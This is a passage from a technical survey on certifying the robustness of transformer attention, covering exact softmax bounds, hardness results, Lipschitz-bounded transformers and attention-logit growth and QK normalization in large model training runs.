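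In the three-token example with logit intervals 0.8 wide, the order is token 3, token 2, token 1. The four candidates are 5.79, 4.25, 3.35 and 5.79, so the minimum is 3.35. For 16 tokens, the algorithm compares 17 candidates, while an exhaustive search compares 65,536. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that the two methods agreed to within rounding error.

They combined this step with CROWN's logit intervals and tested small image classifiers, each with an attention layer over image patches and a linear classifier. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and every pixel could change by up to the stated perturbation. The binary task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. The table gives the share of correctly classified test images for which each method proved that the prediction could not change.

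| Task | Perturbation | CROWN | Exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Each pair of results comes from the same model, so many of the binary classifier's predictions were robust at 0.03 even though CROWN failed to prove it. At 0.05, CROWN's lower bound on the classification margin averaged −74.5, against −2.1 with the exact step. An exact optimum always lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, however wide the logit intervals become, whereas linear bounds on the softmax can go far outside that range. A more accurate softmax calculation therefore removes some of the looseness that limiting the logits might have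 prevented, without changing the model.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no valid method can find a tighter bound from the coefficients and the logit intervals alone. A method with only this information must allow for every combination of logits inside the intervals, including the one that attains the minimum. A tighter bound needs further information, such as the shared query that raised the true minimum from 3.35 to 4.07. In a tiny test case with one attention row, treating the logits as independent accounted for 0.048 of the remaining gap of 0.205, and bounding the values separately from the logits accounted for 0.157. In another, where the attention layer fed a layer of rectifiers, the bounds on the rectifiers caused a gap of 0.625.

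The gain was smaller in models with a feedforward layer after the attention. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the certified share of all test images at perturbation 0.02 rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent. On one of the larger attention blocks, α-CROWN, a slower method that tunes CROWN's linear bounds by optimization, certified 41.0 percent at perturbation 0.03, compared with 33.7 percent for the exact step. At 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7 percent and the exact step 16.3 percent.

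### Why the query-key product makes certification hard

When logits vary independently within intervals, sorting is enough to find the worst case. The difficulty comes from how the tokens produce the logits. Ataei proved that computing the worst case is NP-hard when a query and a key both vary within boxes, even with only two tokens and fixed values. This means no algorithm can be fast on every instance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

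The proof builds a head whose logit encodes maximum cut, the classic hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are separated. The signs of both tokens' entries can vary, and the largest possible logit corresponds to the best division. The output rises with that logit, so anyone who could compute the worst-case output could also solve maximum cut.

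Approximating the output's range, the difference between its largest and smallest values over the allowed inputs, is also hard. In a second theorem, Ataei scales the logit so that it varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the output's range to within 1/200.

Both logits in these hard cases stay between −1 and 1. A soft cap of 50 turns a logit of 1 into 0.9999, and the output still rises with the same product, so capping leaves the problem just as hard. The proof shows that bounding logits by B = 1 is not enough to make certification tractable, but it does not apply directly to QK normalization, which would rescale the vectors in the construction. A bound below 0.56 would exclude these cases, but then no token could receive more than about 3.1 times the weight of another.

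The theorems concern the worst heads someone could construct, and they assume boxes. The complexity for tokens that vary within balls is open. Some useful cases are also easy. If the query is fixed, for example because an attacker cannot change the token at the position where the head's output is read, Ataei computes the exact worst case. Let hⱼ be the value of token j along the output direction of interest. The output can exceed a number λ only if

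Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ)

can be positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token, so the algorithm maximizes the terms separately and adjusts λ until the total is zero. On heads of GPT-2 small this took a median of 0.13 seconds.

The same idea handles lists of allowed substitutions, such as synonyms, even when the query token may change. With 20 words and 10 candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs, but the algorithm needs only about 2,000 logits. The calculation is exact whatever the range of the logits, so limiting that range would not improve the result.

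For a varying query, Ataei's semidefinite program includes the product of each attention weight with the change in its token, so it can account for a change that raises a token's weight and lowers its value at the same time. Its overestimate shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation radius, while the output's actual movement shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius, so the bound becomes relatively more accurate at smaller radii. A method that uses only the logit intervals and the range of each value overestimates on some heads by a fixed share of the output's movement, however small the radius.

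### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts, changing each normalized token vector by up to a given fraction of its length. The table gives the median overestimates for a head attending to five tokens, as multiples of the output's range.

| Query | Size of change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Semidefinite certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
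| Fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The semidefinite certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN takes a few hundredths of a second. Each certificate covers only a single head, and the changes are applied after the block's normalization, so the certificates don't account for any steepness in that step.

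Judging by the measured widths, a typical logit range would have contributed little. Ataei reports the width of the widest interval for the logarithm of an attention weight, which can be up to twice the logit width. Its median was 0.24 for changes of 0.1 percent, 2.65 for 1 percent and 5.24 for 2 percent. GPT-2 small has heads of dimension 64 and no QK normalization. Headwise normalization with unit gains would guarantee B = 8, which still permits logit widths of 16 and log-weight widths of up to 32, far wider than the verifier's own intervals.

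The log-weight widths were still often too large for accurate bounds. On synthetic heads, the methods worked well when the width was below 1, but all of them were loose when it was between 1 and 8 and several tokens competed. At changes of 1 percent, 94 percent of the GPT-2 test cases had widths in that range. Keeping the width below 1 for every input by limiting only the logits would require a B of about 0.25, which would prevent any token from receiving more than 1.65 times the weight of another.

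If one token's logit is clearly the largest over the whole set, the bounds can be tight even when the intervals are wide. On some of Ataei's synthetic heads with very large logits, such a lead made even a simple interval method almost exact. But the verifier could prove such a lead in only two of 6,480 test cases on GPT-2.

The closest test of temperature used the same synthetic heads. Ataei increased the scale of the query-key matrix from 0.1 to 10, which affects the logits in the same way as lowering the temperature by a factor of 100. Halving the scale, equivalent to doubling the temperature, reduced the semidefinite certificate's overestimate to about a quarter of its previous size. Because the heads had at most four tokens and constructed weights, the result concerns the accuracy of the calculation. A model trained at a higher temperature might learn longer queries and keys that undo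 the effect.

How loose a certificate is depends on more than the width of its logit intervals. A token's interval matters little if the token receives almost no attention, or if its value could not push the output towards the worst case. Across the GPT-2 heads, a measure of slack based on interval widths and attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the actual overestimate. Weighting each token's slack by how far its value could exceed the output raised the correlation to 0.91. Methods that limit every logit in the same way cannot target the tokens that matter most.

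### Certificates through several layers

In a deeper network, each layer receives inflated intervals from earlier layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao reduced this inflation with better planes for the query-key products. Besides the plane given earlier, a second plane is tight on the opposite side of the surface. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid upper bound, and the same holds for lower bounds. A quick version of their method chooses one plane for each product by a simple rule. A slower version tunes all the weights by gradient descent to raise the final bound on the margin.

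The tests covered ten sentiment classifiers and 1,400 verification tasks, in which the vector of one word could change. With one layer, the new planes brought little or no gain. With six layers, the slow version certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline's, and the quick version up to 1.8 times. The slow version took between 33.5 and 96.9 times as long, and a six-layer task took about 16 minutes on average. All of the improvement came from analysing the query-key products of the same trained models more carefully.

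Their standard transformers use layer normalization without the division by the standard deviation. QK normalization would add such a division to every head. Ataei explains why such steps are difficult for methods that bound one operation at a time. Suppose 128 numbers change, and the vector of changes has length at most r. The squares of the changes then add up to at most r², but a method that bounds each square separately must allow every number to change by r, so it gets 128r². QK normalization computes a sum of squares for every query and key, so it can loosen a certificate even while it limits the logits.

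The logits may also be a minor source of error in a full block. Ataei followed a change in one token through a GPT-2 block to a head in the next, and examined the part of the response that a linear approximation misses. Bounding each operation separately overestimates this part by a median factor of about 140. The activation function in the feedforward layer and the products of attention weights and values contributed between 79 and 92 percent of the total. Everything else, including the query-key products, the softmax and the normalization, contributed at most about a fifth. Narrower logit intervals would also tighten the bounds on the attention weights and on their products with the values, but not those on the feedforward layer.

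Certified radii for standard transformers remain small. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) used CROWN to prove that an edit to a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and layer normalization had removed one skill and preserved another. The certified radii were 0.0079 to 0.0098, and attacks succeeded with changes as small as 0.03 to 0.1, so the true radii lie between these ranges. Replacing a single token moves its vector by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal.

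Certificates for such replacements would have to cover much wider logit intervals, which a guaranteed range would clip more often. But when clipping gives all tokens the same interval, the bounds no longer show which tokens the head prefers, as in the last row of the three-token table. For token replacements, an exact calculation over a list of candidates looks more promising than bounds over a continuous region that contains them all, though Ataei's version of the exact calculation covers only one head.

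### The comparison that is still missing

None of these four papers verifies a trained model both with and without QK normalization or a soft cap, or at different temperatures. Ataei's semidefinite certificate for attention assumes that each logit is a plain product of two tokens, so it does not cover heads with QK normalization. None of the four uses integral quadratic constraints, which control engineers apply to signals over time.

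A direct test would train several versions of a small transformer on the same data and from the same random starts: ordinary attention, headwise QK normalization, a soft cap, and unit-length queries and keys at several fixed temperatures. Some temperatures should give ranges near 1, since a range of 8 or 11.3 may be too wide to have any effect. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance. Reporting certified accuracy over all test examples, not just the correctly classified ones, would prevent a version from looking good because it classifies fewer examples correctly.

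The perturbations would have to be applied at the network's input, before QK normalization, so that the results reflect the disadvantages of normalization, namely its steepness and extra operations. Each model would then be tested with the same verifiers and attacks, and the attacks would help show whether a version had become more robust or only easier to verify. For single heads with a fixed query, the results could also be compared with the exact worst case if the algorithm that computes it were adapted to normalized keys.

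To measure B's direct contribution, the experimenters would run each verification twice, once with the logit intervals clipped to the guaranteed range and once without, and compare the results. Any advantage that remains without clipping must come from the device's effect on training, such as shorter queries or smaller logit slopes. Recording the logit widths at each layer would show where the intervals first reach the range, and whether the attended token's interval is still higher than the others at that point.

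## Networks trained under an enforced Lipschitz bound

A verifier analyses a network after training. The alternative is to keep the network's Lipschitz bound low during training, so that a certificate needs only the margin and that known bound. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters, without layer normalization, QK normalization or soft caps. A small model had both a low bound and good accuracy, but none of the larger ones did.

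### How a bound compounds with depth

Limiting the logits can at best give each attention block a smaller finite bound, and the network's bound is the product of the bounds of its blocks. Suppose such a limit reduces each attention block's bound from 100 to 10. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so each block contributes a factor of 1 plus its own bound. Over 12 attention blocks, the product falls from 101¹² (about 10²⁴) to 11¹² (about 3 × 10¹²), before counting the feedforward blocks. At a margin of 2, the certified radius is then about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Dot-product attention has no finite bound without some limit on queries and keys, so such a limit is necessary but far from sufficient.

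Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with an average,

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

where N is the number of residual connections, 24 in their larger models. If a block has bound ℓ, the connection has bound 1 + (ℓ − 1)/N. With ℓ = 1 this is exactly 1, so the whole stack has a bound of 1 at any depth, where ordinary connections would give 2²⁴. Keeping ℓ at 1 requires limits on the weights and on the activations, the vectors that the network computes along the way.

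### Limiting every weight matrix

Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its RMS size and a weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can multiply that size. For a square matrix, this factor is the spectral norm. After every training step, they adjust each matrix so that its norm stays at or below a chosen limit w.

They compared several ways of doing this. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, acts mainly on the largest singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in particular directions). It replaces each singular value σ with σ′ = σ − ασ³, then replaces σ′ with σ′ + ασ′³. A few matrix multiplications do this for all singular values at once, without computing any of them.

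The optimizer matters because Muon's updates have norm at most η, the learning rate. Ordinary weight decay at rate λ then keeps the weight norm at or below 1/λ, since at that size the decay removes η per step, the most that an update can add. The soft cap likewise uses the smallest α that offsets the largest possible update. AdamW's updates have no such limit. Across 2,400 training runs of small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

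The remaining changes give every component a known bound. As described earlier, attention divides its dot products by d_h and its output by 3. The feedforward blocks divide their activation function by 1.1289, its maximum slope. Each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, has an RMS size of at most 1.

### From weight norms to a bound for the whole network

The algorithm that computes the bound goes through the network twice.

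1. It first finds an upper limit on the size of the activations at each layer. A feedforward block can enlarge a vector by at most the product of its two weight norms. Attention outputs averages of values, so its limit depends only on the value and output matrices.
2. It then multiplies the bounds of the residual connections. For each attention block it uses the theorem on queries, keys and values of limited size, with the sizes found in the first pass.

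A simplified version, in which every matrix has norm w, shows what happens as the limits loosen. A feedforward block has a bound of w². If token vectors enter an attention block with size at most a, the queries, keys and values have sizes up to wa, and the theorem gives a factor of max(1, w²a²). The three input projections contribute 3w, the output matrix contributes w, and the division by 3 leaves

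ℓ = w² · max(1, w²a²).

The table applies this to 12 attention and 12 feedforward blocks.

| Weight norm w | Limit on token size at the last attention block | Bound of that block | Bound of all 24 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 289 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| 16 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁴² | 10²⁸¹ |

With w = 2, the bound for an attention block rises from 16 in the first block to 289 in the last because the activations grow. If the activations stayed at size 1, the total bound would be about 1,400 instead of 90 million. Doubling the depth to 48 connections leaves the total bound at 1 for w = 1 but raises it to about 3 × 10¹¹ for w = 2. Averaging therefore stops the compounding only while weights and activations stay at unit size, and Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high performance under that restriction.

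### Accuracy at each bound

At small scale, enforcing a Lipschitz bound hurt performance only slightly. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 on a million characters of Shakespeare, and it predicted 60 percent of held-out characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model trained for more steps with AdamW, though they caution that the larger model may be a weak baseline.

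The larger models are based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's size to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly on held-out internet text.

| Weight limit | Method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Speedrun baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
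| 1 | Spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | Spectral hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8 | Spectral soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8 | Spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | Spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model needed a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text to match the baseline. The same architecture diverged without weight limits, so the limits provided the stability that developers usually get from normalization and caps. There are no results for bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so the accuracy that a model with a bound of 1,000 could reach is unknown.

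The model with a bound of 10 has a logit range of about 1, so no token can receive more than roughly 7 times the attention weight of another. This probably explains part of the lost accuracy, but the same weight limits also restrict the feedforward blocks and the output layer, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Most of that bound comes from the model multiplying its output scores by a fixed factor of 8. The rest is consistent with an approximation in spectral normalization, which let weight norms exceed their limit by around 10 percent. In the simplified calculation, norms of 1.1 give a bound of 1.3 for the layers and 10.2 after the factor of 8. The published formula also divides each feedforward bound by 1.1289, although the rescaled activation function already has a slope of 1. Correcting this would add less than 10 percent to the bound. Neither detail matters much for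 comparing models, but a certificate would need proven upper limits on the norms.

To turn these bounds into certified radii, we need the norm in which they hold. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes to both inputs and outputs by the largest RMS size at any token position. If the RMS size of a change to V output scores is r, its Euclidean length is √V · r, so the certificate formula becomes

certified radius = margin / (√(2V) · L).

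With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a margin of 2, the bound of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.0006, and the bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁶⁷. Treating the bounds as Euclidean would give 0.14 and 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The radius limits the RMS size of the change to each token's embedding, and all embeddings may change at once. If two tokens' embeddings have RMS size 1 and point in unrelated directions, replacing one with the other is a change of about 1.4. This is more than 2,000 times the radius of 0.0006, so even the bound of 10 is too large to certify a prediction against replacing a single token.

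The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is almost certainly far above the model's true sensitivity. In the simplified calculation, token sizes can exceed 10²⁰ by the end of the network when the weight norm is 16, but the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. One batch cannot prove a limit for all inputs, but even a proof that token sizes never exceed 160 would leave the calculated bound above 10¹⁰⁰, because most attention blocks would still have a bound of about 1.7 billion. Better limits on activations would remove more than half of the exponent, and the rest comes from multiplying worst cases.

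Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two small image classifiers that don't use attention. Both classified about 45 percent of unaltered images correctly, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. They report no such attacks on the transformers.

### LipsFormer and normalized attention

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) had earlier built *LipsFormer*, an image transformer made entirely of components with Lipschitz bounds, to stabilize training. Its attention normalizes queries, keys and values by dividing each vector x by √(‖x‖² + ε), then multiplies the dot products of the normalized queries and keys by a scale τ. The logits therefore lie between −τ and τ. Normalizing the values also bounds their norms, which QK normalization alone does not do.

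A global bound follows, but it is large. For N tokens and spectral norms of 1, and without further scaling of the output, it is

(2N(N − 1)τ + 2(N − 1)τ + 2N) / √ε.

With 49 tokens, τ = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the Lipschitz bound is about 58 million for one head whose logits stay between −12 and 12. The steepness of normalization near zero contributes a factor of 1,000.

LipsFormer also replaces layer normalization with an operation that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and it multiplies each block's output by a small learned weight before adding it to the input. Qi and colleagues prove that if there are M blocks and this weight is 1/M, the whole network's Lipschitz bound is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest bound of any block. This limit is about 7.4 when κ is 2, and it has about 25 million digits when κ is 58 million.

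The design did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet image classification. A small LipsFormer reached 83.5 percent, against 82.7 percent for the comparable CSwin transformer, and it needed no learning-rate warmup. In shorter runs, the cosine attention reached 81.6 percent and L2 attention 81.3 percent, while ordinary dot-product attention diverged. However, Qi and colleagues control the weight norms only at the start of training, so nothing limited the final Lipschitz bounds of the models that reached these accuracies.

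Newhouse and colleagues rebuilt LipsFormer as a language model within the speedrun. It reached 30.1 percent accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of about 10¹³⁰, while their own model with the spectral soft cap reached 36.5 percent with a smaller bound. LipsFormer was designed for images, which may have put it at a disadvantage. To obtain any bound, they had to change ε from 0 in the official code to 10⁻⁶. They also set N to 128, the head dimension, although N in the theorem is the number of tokens. For 1,024 tokens, the dominant term would be 64 times larger in each of the 12 attention layers, which would add about 22 to the bound's exponent.

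### Transformers built for certified classification

Some image models are designed for certification from the start and trained for large margins as well as small Lipschitz bounds. *CertViT* (2023) uses the L2 attention of Kim and colleagues and reports that simply forcing a transformer's bound down leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) removes attention. It keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but mixes information between image patches by shifting some of each patch's entries to neighbouring positions, an operation that has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and uses no logits.

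The table compares both with CHORD LiResNet, a convolutional network, using the figures Menon and colleagues report. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which its bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
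| CIFAR-10 | CertViT, L2 attention | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT, no attention | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CertViT, L2 attention | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipShiFT, no attention | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 62.1% | 50.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CertViT, L2 attention | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipShiFT, no attention | 36.2% | 28.1% |
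| Tiny ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 48.4% | 37.0% |

CertViT and LipShiFT have similar ordinary accuracy, but LipShiFT, which has no attention, certifies far more images. Attention may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ in training method and several other components. LipShiFT's certified figures may also be too high, because Menon and colleagues multiply the computed bound by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate (the share of entries randomly switched off during training). They describe this step as an empirical compensation, but dropout is inactive when the finished model classifies an image, so it does not justify lowering the bound. In their tests, certified accuracy rose with the dropout rate, which they attribute to this step.

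Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, combined ordinary attention with feedforward layers that have a Lipschitz bound of 1. For a given image, they bound how far each layer's output can move from its original value, then use that distance as the allowed input change for the next layer. The bound for an attention layer has two parts. They compute exactly the effect of changing the tokens with the attention weights fixed, and they use a product of norms to bound the effect of changing the attention weights. The resulting certificates cover real changes to images in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

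The part with fixed attention weights made up most of Havens and colleagues' total. Smaller logit slopes would reduce only the other part, as would replacing their assumed softmax bound of 1 with Nair's constant of 1/2. Controlling the logits more tightly would therefore have improved the certificates for their models only modestly.

For text, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes every linear operation in attention orthogonal, so that it preserves length, and bounds the softmax entry by entry. Three-layer transformers reached certified radii of 1.733 on Yelp reviews and 0.979 on SST, a set of film reviews, compared with 0.061 and 0.110 for the best earlier method. These radii are distances between word embeddings, so they can be compared across methods that use the same embedding space, but not with radii for images. Placing such a transformer on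 top of the language model BERT raised the certified radius for recognizing duplicate questions from 0.071 to 0.368. That radius applies to BERT's output vectors, so the certificate does not cover BERT itself.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models. These results support that judgment, and no later result appears to contradict it. LipShiFT comes closest to a counterexample, but it contains no attention. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 exceeds the 63.0 percent of the best plain convolutional network in Menon and colleagues' comparison but trails that of the stronger residual networks.

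The leading certified image models have moved further from attention. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) suggested replacing attention weights computed from the input with fixed learned ones, which are bounded by construction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses shifts and orthogonal matrices in networks of one to two billion parameters, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the whole network. These networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz-bounded models at a radius of 1, about seven times the radius in the table.

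Attention could still catch up with networks that don't use it if its layers had a Lipschitz bound of 1 without any restriction on activations. Furuya and colleagues point to an anonymous 2026 submission that constructs such a layer, with a bound that does not depend on sequence length. Stacking these layers would not increase the bound, but the model would still have to learn large margins and match the accuracy of networks without attention.

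## What records of large training runs show

Few developers of large models enforce a Lipschitz bound, but most now limit attention logits in some way to keep training from failing. Their technical reports and released code show which method they chose and why, and occasionally how large the logits became. We can also work out from these records whether a finished model has a logit range that a certificate could use.

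### The instabilities of 2023

In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google scaled vision transformers to 22 billion parameters and found that attention logits in very large models could grow until the softmax gave almost all the weight to one token. Training then became unstable, and they applied layer normalization to the queries and keys to prevent this. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the growth in small models by raising the learning rate, which allowed the problem to be studied with much less compute. Zhai and colleagues connected unstable training with attention that concentrates on very few tokens, and proposed σReparam to address it.

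Later developers give much the same reason for using QK normalization. Grigorev adopted it because query and key norms can grow without limit and saturate the softmax. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) still cites Dehghani's and Wortsman's work for its benefit. Stable training requires that the logits stop growing, but a maximum of 50 or 100 is low enough, so their range need not be small.

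### From soft caps to normalized queries and keys

Google's Gemma 2 used a soft cap of 50 on attention logits. Gemma 3 dropped the cap and normalized each head's queries and keys instead. Su suspects that Google had noticed the weakness he found in his own tests, where the logits before the cap kept growing. After the change, a certificate has to use a logit range that depends on learned gains instead of a fixed one, but normalization also limits the slope of the logits.

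Qwen 3, from Alibaba, also uses query-key normalization, and it removed the query and key biases that earlier Qwen models used. Those biases produced the logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen 3's code, all heads of a layer share one list of query gains and one list of key gains, so these two short lists determine the range of the layer's attention logits.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open models, normalize queries and keys layerwise. OLMo 2's developers also moved each block's normalization from its input to its output, and the training loss spiked less often. Because their comparison combined both changes, it doesn't show how much QK normalization contributed.

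Meta's Llama 4 uses the most convenient version of query-key normalization for a proof. Its released code passes only the vector and the constant ε to the normalization function, so there are no learned gains. In every layer that uses this normalization, the attention logits are at most √d_h in absolute value, or 11.3 for a head dimension of 128. The code makes the normalization optional, so a certificate would have to handle any layer without it separately.

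DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, in which learned matrices expand short compressed vectors into queries and keys. The model normalizes the compressed vectors but not the expanded ones, so the range of the attention logits is finite but grows with the spectral norms of the matrices. Su reports very large logits in the released model, which its developers trained with Adam, so normalizing before the expansion does not prevent the logits from growing large.

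The clearest record of QK normalization stabilizing a troubled run comes from Marin, an open training project at Stanford. Its 32-billion-parameter run had frequent loss spikes. The team tried clipping the updates, skipping steps with unusual losses or gradients, and switching to the Muon optimizer, but none of these worked. Adding QK normalization mid-run ended a spike from which the model had not been recovering. Marin's trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly without it, so size alone does not predict the instability.

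Marin publishes its failures as they happen, but most developers describe only the run that succeeded. We can therefore learn little from published records about how often runs fail without protection or with QK normalization. Arcee's AFM-4.5B does not use QK normalization, and Cohere left it out of Tiny Aya because the model's developers found that it could interact badly with long inputs.

### Kimi K2's logit curve

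Kimi K2 has the most detailed published history of attention logits in a very large model. Before the main run, the Kimi Team trained a 53-billion-parameter model using Muon without clipping. *Kimi K2* shows that model's largest logit rising quickly past 1,000. The plot covers only about 15,000 steps, so it doesn't show whether the logits would have fallen later.

Su conjectures that Muon makes this growth more likely. Muon makes all the singular values of an update equal, so each update pushes the weight matrix in every direction, including those in which it already stretches vectors most. Su assumes that Adam's updates act mainly in a few directions, which coincide less often with the ones the matrix stretches most. A logit depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so growth in one amplifies growth in the other. In support, Su points to evidence that Muon spreads a matrix's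 singular values more evenly.

The main run lasted about 220,000 steps, with QK-Clip's threshold set to 100.

- From about step 7,000, some heads began to exceed the threshold. Muon kept pushing their logits up and QK-Clip kept pulling them down, so the largest logit stayed near 100.
- After about step 70,000, the largest logit of every head fell below 100 and QK-Clip no longer had any effect.
- The training loss showed no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

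Su attributes the decline to weight decay, which can shrink the weights once training is stable. Results from Moonlight, a smaller model with 16 billion parameters, support this explanation, because its largest logit rose to 120 and then fell without any clipping. If the explanation is right, QK-Clip helps early in training and contributes little after that.

Only a few heads in each layer had exploding logits. An early version of QK-Clip shrank the weights of every head in a layer whenever one head passed the threshold, and the weights of heads that didn't have the problem drifted towards zero. The team then switched to clipping each head separately. They had previously tried lower learning rates and stronger weight decay for the query and key weights, but neither worked.

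Large logits can stay stable during training, so a high logit in a finished model does not necessarily mean that its training had problems. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* reports further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three optimizers, during which the largest logit stayed within 1 percent of its original value of 4,800. Clipping at 100 would have shrunk the large but stable logits of about 27 heads.

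### The open models of 2026

Kimi (2026) presents Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K2, as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), most of its layers replace softmax attention with linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Because these layers have no softmax, bounding logits does not help certify them. A proof would instead have to bound how long a change to one token persists in the state and how far it moves the output.

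The remaining layers use latent attention with a gate, a factor computed from the input that multiplies a head's output. In an earlier comparison, such gates reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of directing its attention to a token that carries little information. Qwen2.5's largest logits come from heads that direct their attention to such tokens, so gates might remove one cause of large logits, but the comparison did not measure logits. For a certificate, the gate adds another product of two quantities that depend on the input.

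Kimi K3 has no rotary position encoding (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*), which makes it simpler to calculate a range from weights. Each head has a single matrix linking a query's token to a key's token, whereas with rotary encoding that matrix would change with the distance between the tokens.

Other developers have kept their existing method and adjusted it. Motif 3 still clips its weights, and Qwen3-Next stores each QK normalization gain as its difference from 1. Weight decay then pulls the gain towards 1 instead of 0, which keeps the logit range near √d_h.

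### Gains that kept growing in Kumo Tabular

Learned gains are the weak point of QK normalization as a source of guarantees. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers with up to 214 million parameters that predict missing labels in a table from its labelled rows. In longer runs and larger models, the learned gains that multiply the logits grew excessively. Without QK normalization, abrupt jumps in the gradients and the training loss followed.

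Adding QK normalization helped, but it did not stop the growth. The development model had query gains, key gains and a further learned scale for each query entry. With G_q, G_k and C as the largest of each, its range before any scaling for length was

B = √d_h · G_q · G_k · C.

Normalization holds only the √d_h factor constant. If each of the other three factors grows by half, the range widens 3.4 times, from 8 to 27 for heads of dimension 64. In the run that Qu and colleagues show, the gains and scales in one layer kept growing while the training loss stayed almost constant, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the widening range. The gradients grew only later.

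Qu and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. An average over many different value vectors is short because the vectors partly cancel, so concentrating attention on a few rows makes the head's output longer. If the longer output lowers the loss, training tends to raise the logits further. Normalizing the attention output did stabilize their development runs, as expected under this explanation, but it lowered accuracy in short tests.

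They removed the learned gains and the scale for each query entry. The released models keep one learned coefficient α per head, which multiplies the logits together with the logarithm of the number of keys n, and weight decay pulls it towards zero. With the usual division by √d_h, a head of dimension 64 has the range

B = 8 · α · ln n.

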